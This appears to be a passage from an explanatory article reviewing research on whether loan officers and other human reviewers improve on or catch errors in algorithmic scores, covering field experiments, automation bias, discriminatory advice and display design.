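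The effect was largest for borrowers who also owed money to other lenders. The 2025 paper attributes this to the complexity of such cases. The revision by Chen and colleagues attributes it to algorithm aversion, arguing that the model has an advantage in these cases and officers may wrongly prefer their own judgement. It quotes the attitude that "we have better judgement than the model". The profit figures alone can't show whether officers find these cases too complicated or are too confident in their own judgement.

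The revision also repeated the analysis assuming that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the model, up to the model's limit. This removes the problem in the worked example. The benefits of long comments and family support became smaller and were no longer statistically significant, while explanations of lawsuits and unusual cash flows still helped. The harm from being behind colleagues and from borrowers' other loans also remained. Liu adds that officers may approve doubtful applicants mainly when they hear something favourable about them. The data leave out everyone the officers refused, so the results may exaggerate the value of soft information.

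Together, the circumstances in the table explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' contributions. They may help a lender design the job, but they would be little use for predicting which decisions will go wrong.

### A new pay rule

From 1 July 2024, the company gave equal weight in officers' evaluations to the number of loans they approved and the default rate of their loans from the previous 12 months. Before then, loan quality had been a less explicit part of the evaluations.

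Soft information then became more valuable. For instance, the benefit associated with family support rose from 0.41 to 1.34 percentage points. When the officer came from the same province as the borrower, this had a harmful effect of 1.58 points in the first half of the year, but in the second half the effect was no longer clearly different from zero. Officers now had more reason to care about defaults, so they may have looked harder for useful facts and done fewer favours.

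Other problems got worse. The harm associated with borrowers' other loans doubled, and officers started to do worse in the busiest hours, which had not affected their performance before. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rule made decisions more demanding, so complexity and tiredness mattered more. Pressure from colleagues also did more harm, perhaps because the number of approvals still made up half the evaluation.

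The rule applied to all officers from the same day, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The researchers also excluded loans that had not ended when they collected the data, which probably removed more of the later loans. The comparison shows how the influence of each circumstance changed, but not whether officers' overall results improved.

### Reversing the model's refusals

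The model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample, so these officers clearly did not always follow its recommendations. However, the sample includes only approved loans, and 61% can be much higher than the share of all recommended refusals that officers overrode.

Suppose the model approves 200 of 1,000 applications and refuses 800, and officers accept all 200 approvals but reverse 312 refusals. Reversed refusals then make up 61% of the 512 approved loans. But the officers also accepted 61% of the model's refusals (488 of 800) and agreed with the model on 688 of the 1,000 applications. The company's real figures may be quite different, because the study does not cover applications that officers refused.

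The officers also had a special reason to disagree with the model. The company had hired them because the model was refusing too many applicants, and it rewarded them for approving loans. When the model refused an applicant, it may have estimated the risk correctly but found no legal interest rate that would cover it.

By contrast, Gsenger and Strle report that the operators in a study by Schäufele seldom questioned the system. Those operators could file a complaint, whereas the Chinese officers could approve the loan themselves. A complaint takes extra effort and someone else decides whether it succeeds, so differences in authority and incentives could explain much of the contrast. A second-hand account of one study also can't show how common such deference is among lending staff.

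Some of the reversals in China seem to have drawn on information the model lacked. An officer's contribution was 1.07 points higher when she reversed a refusal and explained a lawsuit than on other reversals. A similar explanation made no clear difference when she agreed with the model's approval. This fits the plaintiff's case, where the model might count the lawsuit against him and the officer finds out it is harmless.

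Letting officers reverse refusals also allowed more favouritism. When an officer and a borrower shared a home province, the officer's contribution was 1.62 points lower on reversed refusals, but there was no clear effect on loans the model had approved. On average, reversed refusals earned less than loans that both the model and the officer approved, which suggests the model's refusals contained useful information, although the reversed loans were also smaller and carried lower interest rates.

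### More discretion for suppliers

The Chinese study had to estimate what would have happened without the officers. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by giving some lenders more discretion than others. The slider experiment mentioned earlier, from *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), did this with 428 lenders, which were suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later (trade credit). They used an online platform whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit.

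At the end of November 2018, half of the suppliers received the slider, which let them adjust the recommended limits. The platform told them to use it if they had private information about a customer. These suppliers did not lend more in total. They reduced many limits slightly, raised fewer limits by larger amounts, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores.

Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others, and fewer of their bills went to debt collectors. Suppliers often know things that a platform doesn't. One, for example, had recorded a customer's promise: "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys".

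The slider did not help with opaque borrowers overall, but it did help with private companies that had no social media accounts. For private companies that had accounts, where it did not help, the researchers suggest that the model was already using some of the information the companies publish online.

Where many suppliers competed for the same customers, payment got worse with the slider. Suppliers with the slider also saw a much larger increase in orders, so they may have knowingly accepted late payments to win business. That would be a bad decision by the model's standard of prompt payment, but the supplier might still earn more. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), describes the effects as more pronounced in competitive markets but doesn't mention that payment there got worse.

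The experiment gives better evidence than the Chinese study that discretion can help, but it was short, and a "default" could mean a bill a few days late. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the recommended limits to some extent, so the experiment measures the effect of extra discretion rather than of any human involvement. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

### People and software working separately

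Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that software did better than people in an American car-loan experiment. From 2013, a large lender randomly assigned each application to software or to a human underwriter, who decided whether to lend and at what price. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans. Profitability was 26.4% on the underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the software's, a relative gain of about 10%. The software's loans also had a default rate 1.6 points lower, although they carried higher interest rates.

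Some of this gap may reflect the underwriters' incentives. For high-risk borrowers, the company restricted loans above 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved a disproportionate number of risky loans just below that limit, and charged less for them than the software did. Three years later, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, reports that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay based on their loans' performance. An underwriter could therefore profit from winning a loan that was bad for her employer.

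The published paper, *Rise of the Machines* (2024), reports that people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on complex ones. This could mean people are less able to analyse complicated cases. Indarte asks whether complex loans are also easier to manipulate, in which case incentives might explain part of that result too. She would like to see data on rejected applicants to confirm that the random assignment worked.

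Liu's *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020) more directly separates loan officers' ability from the information they have. At a large Chinese small-business lender, officers saw a borrower's recorded data, made phone calls to learn more, and chose the size of the loan. Borrowers were assigned to officers at random. Liu trained a model on some of the loans and tested it on others by simulating larger loans to the borrowers it predicted were more likely to repay. In the simulation, the lender's profit rose by at least 38%.

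The model found 147 variables that were useful for predicting repayment, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. Officers also overreacted to striking bad figures in a borrower's accounts. Such figures appeared for 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted and 15.8% of those who did not. If one borrower in ten defaults, a striking bad figure raises the estimated chance of default only to about 16.5%:

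(0.10 × 0.281) / (0.10 × 0.281 + 0.90 × 0.158) = 16.5%

The warning is real, but an officer who treats it as decisive will lend too little to many people who would have repaid.

The same figures also prompted officers to find out more. To measure this soft information, Liu built a second model that predicted each officer's decisions from the recorded data. The part of a decision that this model could not predict strongly predicted how the loan turned out, so the officers knew something useful that was not in the data. A lending model that Liu trained on loans from the officers who were best at gathering soft information did better than either people or the original model. A lender could therefore benefit from its officers' knowledge without asking them to review each recommendation.

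### Why the answers differ

The studies' main results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare different things. The car lender's underwriters and the officers in Liu's study worked without the model's recommendation, so their results don't show whether they could have improved on it. Costello and colleagues tested the effect of extra discretion for people who already had a recommendation, and Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of having a person make the final decision.

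People also had different information. A supplier may have dealt with a customer for ten years, and the Chinese officers interviewed every applicant. Indarte doubts that the car-loan result would hold for small-business lending, where soft information matters more. The supplier experiment somewhat supports this doubt, since people helped only where the model probably had little information.

The suppliers could leave the slider unchanged when they had nothing to add, but the Chinese officers had to decide every application, including those at the end of a long day, and saw reminders on a company screen when they were falling behind. How a lender asks its staff to use the model may matter too. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question AI recommendations.

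The studies of suppliers, car loans and Chinese small businesses give much less evidence of whether people catch a model's failures. The suppliers' customers paid more promptly on average, but that average doesn't show what share of the model's mistakes the suppliers corrected, and the platform did not save their slider adjustments. The car underwriters had no recommendations to correct. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an officer who approves someone the model refused may have caught a mistake if the loan is repaid, but if she refuses someone the model approved, there is no repayment record to judge her by. To measure how many failures officers catch, researchers need cases where they already know the recommendation is wrong, for example because they planted the error.

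## Do reviewers notice when a score is wrong or unfair?

Researchers can plant errors to find out how many a reviewer catches. The share she must catch to reduce the total number of wrong decisions depends on how many correct ones she overturns. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and each would lead to a wrong decision. A reviewer corrects 60% of these and wrongly overturns 10% of the other 950 decisions. She fixes 30 mistakes and makes 95 new ones, so the lender ends up with 115 wrong decisions instead of 50. Only 30 of her 125 overrides (24%) are right.

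If both kinds of mistake cost the same, her review helps only when

50 × catch rate > 950 × false-override rate

Her catch rate must therefore be more than 19 times her false-override rate, because there are 19 sound scores for every wrong one. The requirement is easier to meet where errors are more common:

| Share of scores that are wrong | Catch rate must exceed false-override rate by a factor of | Highest false-override rate a reviewer can afford if she catches 60% of errors |
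|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 40% |

This is an argument for sending the yellow files to people, provided the model does make more mistakes on the files it marks as uncertain. The factor of 19 falls to 4.75 if leaving a mistake uncorrected does four times as much harm as changing a correct decision to a wrong one.

A reviewer who can't tell wrong scores from sound ones will override both at the same rate. Her factor is then 1, and her overrides do more harm than good unless more than half the scores are wrong.

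### Students who left the worst predictions alone

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment that found a factor slightly below 1. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each student's profile listed nine facts, such as favourite subject, and came with a prediction from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some participants had to accept the prediction, while 184 could change it before submitting.

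Participants who could change the predictions did so 63% of the time. They changed 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. They also made smaller changes to the least accurate predictions. Their final answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, slightly worse than the 17.4 for participants who had to accept the prediction. They still felt more confident in their answers than those participants did.

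Even careful participants could have missed these errors, because they had the same nine facts as the model and never learned how the students had actually done. A prediction was badly wrong when a student did much better or worse than those facts suggested, and the profile usually gave no sign of that. A credit analyst who rereads the data the model used is in a similar position.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict whether loan applicants would repay, with the help of a model's risk estimate that was presented in several different ways. With every presentation, participants could not reliably judge how accurate the model's predictions or their own were, and they did not adjust how much they relied on the model to how well it was performing. The same was true when participants predicted the behaviour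 of criminal defendants awaiting trial.

### Bankers with fair and unfair advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources, because students and online workers don't assess loan applicants for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each loan applicant would receive 100 points, worth 4.30 euros, which would grow to 300 points. The applicant decided how many points to send back to the lender and could keep them all. Job applicants added up as many short sums as they could in five minutes.

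The professionals then made twelve choices, each between two applicants. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and they earned more if the person they chose repaid more or solved more sums. A third chose without advice. Another third saw grades from a fair model, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a discriminatory model, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

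The Commission's summaries seem to disagree about what happened. *Fair decision-making* (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reports that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice", but *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the model was fair.

In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants followed advice from the fair and discriminatory models about equally, but followed neither closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A group that followed the advice in one pair out of ten and tossed a coin for the others would produce the same figure. The grades still had some influence after the researchers controlled for the applicants' characteristics, but it was no stronger for the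 fair model than for the discriminatory one.

For the bankers, ignoring the advice was expensive. In the full report on the experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, give the average repayment from the applicants they chose:

| Advice | Points repaid by the applicants bankers chose | Points repaid if bankers had always followed the advice |
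|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | – |
| Fair model | 107 | 115 |
| Discriminatory model | 110 | 120 |

An applicant picked at random would have repaid 108 points, so the bankers did no better than chance, with or without advice. The comparison may overstate the models' performance, because they were trained on the same 528 applicants that the bankers were judging. It may also be unfair to the bankers, because repayment in this game was voluntary. Experience with borrowers who are legally bound to repay may not help much in guessing how generous a stranger will be.

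### How weak advice changed who was chosen

Participants followed the advice only slightly, but even a slight influence can matter if it pushes every decision in the same direction. The advice affected the two sexes and nationalities differently. Participants without a model tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared. With the discriminatory model, choices moved towards men and Germans. The conference paper by Gaudeul and colleagues describes the gender result as discrimination against women, while in the full report this reversal appears mainly among male participants.

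These results combine bankers and human-resources staff. Bankers who received no advice showed no clear preference by gender or nationality, and gave more weight to income than the human-resources staff did.

Before making their choices, participants also stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those who preferred Italians chose Italians more often, and those who preferred women chose women more often. These preferences influenced choices about as much with the fair model as with no model. Participants could still see each applicant's gender and nationality, so both still affected their decisions even when the model did not use them.

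Some researchers fear that a fair model could increase discrimination. An employer who dislikes hiring women but judges ability poorly will sometimes hire a better-qualified woman because he overestimates how much better she is. With an accurate model, he can see when she is only slightly better and choose the man every time. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this effect and found no consistent sign of it.

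Participants do not seem to have recognised the discriminatory model as unfair. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated it no less fair than other participants rated the fair model, even though the researchers had told them it used gender and nationality. Each participant saw only one model, as a loan officer usually does, so they had nothing to compare it with.

Participants who said in the questionnaire that they had relied on the model were no more likely than others to have followed it. A bank may therefore learn little by asking its staff how much they depend on the score.

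### Seeing unfairness and accepting it

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest another reason why people accept unfair advice. Some understood that a recommendation depended on nationality and accepted it because it made economic sense to them. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one finance professional. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests or instructions, participants generally put the company first.

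The experiment gave some reason to see a conflict between profit and fairness, since following the discriminatory model would have earned bankers more than following the fair one. A reviewer who thinks her job is to protect the bank's profits might notice that a score is unfair and not change it. She hasn't necessarily made a commission error by the bank's standard, but the applicant has still suffered discrimination.

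Some participants also trusted themselves more than the model for mistaken reasons. The models could consider how age, income and education fitted together, but these participants believed that only they could do so and that the model judged each characteristic separately. Gaudeul and colleagues note that their own display encouraged this misunderstanding by grading each characteristic separately. They also acknowledge that people may be worse than the model at weighing combinations.

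The interviewees were volunteers, so their views may not be typical of the 1,411. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and wanted to know how their decisions had turned out.

### Hotline workers and a faulty score

Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, handled wrong scores better. They take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. The tool also marked investigation as mandatory when a child seemed most likely to end up in care, although a worker could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

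For some time, a technical fault replaced some of the tool's input data with zeros. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with scores recalculated from the correct data.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were even better at compensating for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. When the correct score would have triggered the mandatory label, workers were about equally likely to investigate a case regardless of the score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

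The workers had picked out cases that the social workers who visited the families also considered serious. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an understated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

The evidence is less encouraging about scores that were too high. When the tool overstated the risk, workers were not clearly less likely to investigate, except among the highest scores. They still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases, though some of those may have deserved investigation for other reasons.

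In lending, understating risk can mean approving someone who is likely to default, while overstating it can mean refusing someone who would have repaid. If credit analysts behaved like the hotline workers, they would protect the lender from the model's mistakes better than they would protect the applicant.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but more readily accepted mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenders. The mistakes reviewers catch may depend partly on which outcome they fear most. Loan officers might therefore behave differently from child-welfare hotline workers, since a loan officer may fear having a default on her own record, while a hotline worker may fear leaving a child in danger.

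### What the hotline workers knew

The hotline workers had information that many credit analysts lack. They had heard the call, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the family in the county's own records, which still showed the correct data despite the fault in the tool. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

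Whether a credit analyst could do the same depends on where the error is. Suppose the nurse's income is correct on her payslip and in the bank's records, but the software passes it to the model as zero. An analyst who opens the payslip can see that the low score makes no sense. But if the credit bureau has recorded someone else's default under the nurse's name, the analyst and the model may both be relying on the same wrong record. To find the mistake, the analyst needs information from outside the bureau, such as a conversation with the nurse.

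It is also unclear whether the hotline workers noticed the fault. The tool showed them a score without the data behind it. They may have judged each case from the call and the records and given the score little weight when it didn't fit. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the tool had displayed its data, but might also have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

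It makes no difference to the child whether the worker noticed the fault or worked around it unknowingly, but it matters to the organisation because workers can't report a fault they don't know about. The tool will then keep producing wrong scores, including in cases where the call gives the worker too little information to compensate for them.

Other public officials have agreed with their software almost every time. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Its users accept 96.8% of its assessments, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. The agreement rate doesn't show how many wrong assessments they could have recognised. But if errors are common, reviewers who change only about 3% of assessments can't be correcting most of them.

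### Two scores for the same applicant

A score can also be arbitrary without being clearly wrong, because two models that are equally accurate overall may disagree about a particular person. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) used such disagreements in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* to test how much a score influences admissions staff at a selective American university.

The researchers built two models that predicted from past decisions whether the university would admit an applicant. Both used the same kinds of information, but one was trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. Each model rated applicants from 1 to 10, and the two gave different ratings to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the staff saw only one of the two ratings, chosen at random, and were not told when the other was different.

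Among the applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the higher rating and 4.0% of those shown with the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance, and it did not grow consistently when the models disagreed more.

Lee and colleagues conclude that any effect was no larger than about one percentage point. So few applicants got in that a one-point effect would raise an applicant's chance by a quarter, from about 4% to 5%. The experiment therefore makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't show that the rating made no difference.

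It also shows that a simple comparison can mislead. The random assignment revealed little or no influence of the ratings on staff decisions, even though applicants with higher ratings were much more likely to get in. Strong applicants probably had high ratings and would have impressed the staff anyway. A bank likewise can't conclude that its loan officers defer to the score just because they approve more applicants with good scores.

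The experiment does not show that the staff caught errors, since neither rating was known to be wrong. They may have understood that small differences meant little, or they may have paid so little attention to the ratings that they would also have ignored a useful one.

### From admissions to loans

The university used its ratings differently from how most lenders use credit scores. Staff could use a rating to decide which applications to read first, but the university did not admit or reject anyone automatically based on it. Staff also read essays and recommendation letters. A loan officer who interviews a business owner for half an hour may have comparable evidence of her own, but an analyst with a score, a bureau record and five minutes does not.

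Experts who have such evidence and the authority to use it can make decisions fairer as well as more accurate. Lee and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues on the Allegheny hotline, where workers reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children they investigated to 9%, from the 20% that would have resulted from following the tool alone. But Lee and colleagues also cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges set harsher conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A lender that gives its officers more discretion could see either result.

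A score can also influence an officer who doesn't follow it. According to Lee and colleagues, Green and Chen later found in laboratory work that risk scores can change how people weigh risk against other considerations. An officer who sees the nurse's default risk at the top of the screen may think less about whether she can live on what is left after the instalments, even if the officer overrides the score.

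A lender's choice of model can also determine whether a person reviews an application. Suppose one model gives an applicant 565 points and an equally accurate one gives her 555. If the lender automatically refuses anyone below 560, a person will review her application only if the lender uses the first model.

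## What helps a reviewer catch more errors?

A lender can get its reviewers to catch more wrong scores by making them more suspicious, but they will then overturn more sound ones too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and a training course raises the share of wrong scores a reviewer catches from 60% to 80%. She corrects 10 more mistakes. But the course also raises the share of sound scores she overturns from 2% to 4%, which adds 19 new mistakes, so the lender ends up with nine more wrong decisions than before. To reduce errors overall, the lender has to help her tell wrong scores from sound ones, or send her the files where wrong scores are common.

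### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to look harder at the evidence before deciding. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) with 181 participants who flew a simulator with a fallible aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Having to answer for speed did not help. Checking a gauge takes time, so a person judged on speed has a reason to skip it.

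A manager who asks an officer only why a file took two days holds her accountable for speed, while asking how she knew that the default on the bureau's record was the nurse's gives her a reason to compare the dates of birth. The closest test of this in lending is the Chinese company's pay rule, which rewarded both approvals and low defaults and had mixed effects.

Accountability may do less to help experienced staff catch errors. In the 1998 flight study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some of the professional pilots accountable, and this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Pilots are also already responsible for their passengers'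 lives every working day, so an experimenter can't add much. Similarly, a loan officer who already signs every approval might not change her behaviour if the bank asks for one more signature.

Which decisions the bank asks a reviewer to justify could matter more. If she must write down reasons only when she overrides the score, agreeing with it is easier. The bank could also ask for reasons on a random sample of agreements. Explaining fifty a month, at ten minutes each, would take a little over eight hours.

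### Warnings, prompts and a second reader

Skitka's experiment with students working alone and in pairs also compared three ways of briefing them. One group was told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another was told they must. A third group was told to check everything and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Out of six wrong instructions, the three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59. Only the lesson about errors made a statistically significant difference. Showing half the students the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid had no effect.

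So a briefing can work, but this one reduced only commission errors. The students still missed faults that the aid failed to announce. A wrong instruction can remind a person of the lesson, but an unannounced fault gives her no reminder, and she still has to attend to the joystick. In a bank, a red light might remind an officer that credit bureaus sometimes confuse two people, but she can't distinguish a green light on a file with a forged payslip from any other green light.

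It makes sense that the "Verify" prompt failed, since it appeared whether the instruction was right or wrong. A bank could easily add a similar message to every loan file, but it would probably help just as little. A message that appears only when two dates of birth differ would alert the officer to a possible error.

Adding a second person didn't help either. Skitka connects this with social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group. She cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to detect brief flashes on a screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

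A lender could reduce loafing by having the second analyst decide without seeing the first one's decision. If each independently catches 60% of wrong scores, together they will catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). But if each also overturns 5% of sound scores, and either can overturn a score alone, together they will overturn nearly 10% of sound scores. With 50 wrong scores in 1,000, adding the second analyst would correct 12 more wrong scores but overturn about 45 more sound ones. It would be better to have the two analysts discuss the files they disagree on, though the lender would still pay for two reviews.

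### Letting people see the aid fail

Manzey and colleagues used the spacecraft simulation to compare people who had experienced the aid failing with people who had only heard that it could. All 88 engineering students knew that the aid was imperfect and had instructions to check its diagnoses. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end.

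Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92.0%. After the early failure, students slowly regained trust in the aid as it went on working, but they kept checking almost everything. They seem to have formed a habit of checking that did not depend on continuing to distrust the aid.

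More checking would not have prevented every error. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen.

A bank could train its analysts on a mix of old files, some in which it knows the score was wrong and others in which the score was sound. An analyst might refuse an applicant in the exercise and then learn that the default on the applicant's record belonged to someone else. The training would mainly require analysts' time and the work of finding good examples.

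This training will probably help less in lending, for two reasons. The second failure in the experiment came within hours of the first, while an analyst might not meet another for months. The spacecraft's readings also showed conclusively whether the automation was right, so extra checking could only help a suspicious student. An analyst who has just seen several bad scores may start rejecting correct ones on weak evidence. The bank can check for this by including files with correct scores in the exercise.

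### Information or a recommendation

Software can show a person what is happening without recommending what to do. In an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. One display identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no display, and the harm was greater when the display also recommended a response. This happened even though the pilots could feel that the aircraft was not behaving as the display indicated.

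Manzey and colleagues did not find this difference in their own first experiment. Their spacecraft aid gave one group of students only a diagnosis, recommended actions to a second group, and carried out the repair for a third once they approved it. When the diagnosis was wrong, 6, 7 and 5 of the 14 students in each group followed it, respectively. Of the 14 students who had no aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Groups this small could hide a moderate difference, but the results also suggest that a confident wrong diagnosis can cause most of the errors even without a recommended action.

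The degree of automation rises as software moves from gathering information to making decisions, or does more of the work at either stage. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that a higher degree of automation brings larger gains when the software works and larger losses when it fails, a trade-off known as the lumberjack effect. People who leave more to software look less at the process and understand less of what the software is doing, so they are poorly prepared to take over.

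*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with a simulated robot arm. Some participants steered the arm by hand, others steered it along an orange guide line, and others watched an autopilot follow the line. After hours of faultless operation, wrong coordinates directed the line into a table, and the warning of nearby obstacles also failed. The autopilot had produced the best results until then, but it produced the worst when the coordinates were wrong. The guide line helped less than the autopilot before the failure but did little harm during it.

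*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) did not find this trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale simulator, though Wickens and others dispute that it was a proper test. The trade-off may not hold in every workplace.

If the trade-off does hold for loan files, the best display depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose an analyst who sees only an estimated risk decides wrongly on 3% of the files where the model is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. With a red or green light, she decides wrongly on 1% and 70%:

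| Wrong scores in 1,000 | Wrong decisions with the estimate only | Wrong decisions with the light |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.5 | 44.5 |
| 100 | 67 | 79 |

The light works better than showing the analyst only the estimate if the model performs as it did in testing, but worse if the model's error rate doubles. Even when the model performs as it did in testing, 35 of the 50 applicants with wrong scores get a wrong decision with the light, compared with 20 when the analyst sees only the estimate. Lenders have run a related experiment in which some suppliers could use a slider to adjust a recommended limit, but it varied the suppliers' discretion, not whether they saw a recommendation.

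Direct answers may also cause harm that appears only later. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher reports from their own work that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on those that supported deliberation. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at detecting even obvious errors. A bank that judged a new display by its first month would see faster decisions but miss this effect.

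### Showing the evidence and the uncertainty

A bank can keep the recommendation and put the evidence next to it. Wickens describes an experiment in which 48 people experienced in air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a long run of good advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft into conflict with a third one. Half of the participants also had a side-view display that showed the aircraft's altitudes. The display helped slightly while the aid worked and greatly reduced the harm from its first failure.

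The display worked because it showed the facts the recommendation depended on, in a form people could take in quickly. For the nurse's file, a bank could show her name, address and date of birth beside the details attached to the recorded default. It could not do the same for 400 variables, so someone has to choose the few comparisons most likely to expose a mistake.

Making a check easier can also make people more likely to do it. Students in the first spacecraft experiment opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when a check required only two. They completed 93.1% of the steps when it required three or four readings, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system. These differences are small, but the students were well trained. An analyst who must log into another program and wait for a document is more tempted to skip the check.

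Software can also show people how much to trust it in each case. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, told 15 instructor pilots only the overall reliability of a decision aid for icing, and showed another 15 a continually updated measure of the aid's confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a simulator. Those who saw the updated confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

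Two applicants can have the same credit score even if one score is less certain. A model might estimate a 5% risk of default for both, using data on thousands of similar borrowers for the first but extrapolating for the second because its data included only a handful of people like her. The analyst would see 5% in both cases. A warning about thin data would show which applicant to ask for more evidence.

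A pilot whose first response fails feels the aircraft shake, so she can correct both her action and her view of the aid within seconds. The analyst gets no such signal, so she depends more on the confidence measure being right. That measure may be wrong for the same reason as the score. If the bureau has confused two people, for example, the model's confidence can be very high even though the score describes the wrong person.

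### What an explanation can tell an analyst

Lenders can explain a score by listing the main reasons for it or by showing how much each variable contributed. A common method starts with the average risk of all applicants and divides up the difference between that figure and the individual estimate. If the average is 3%, the nurse's estimate might break down like this:

3.0% + 1.5 (low balance at month's end) + 0.8 (recent loan enquiries) − 1.3 (regular salary) = 4.0%

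With a big-data model, such a list can save the analyst a lot of time. If a recorded default adds 14 percentage points, she knows which of the 400 entries to check first. But the list would look the same whether the default was the nurse's or someone else's, because the software calculates it from the same record either way.

The list also leaves out information the model didn't have, such as the severance pay that would support a man until his pension. The nurse's low balance added 1.5 points to her estimated risk, in combination with everything else in her file. That doesn't mean her risk would fall by 1.5 points if she kept more money in her account, because the figure doesn't show whether low balances cause defaults.

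Recent experiments give little evidence that explanations alone help people catch mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. At these rates, if the advice were right in 75 of 100 cases, explanations would lead to about three more appropriate responses, even though people caught no more of the wrong advice. A lender that measured only overall performance could easily conclude that explanations had improved its oversight.

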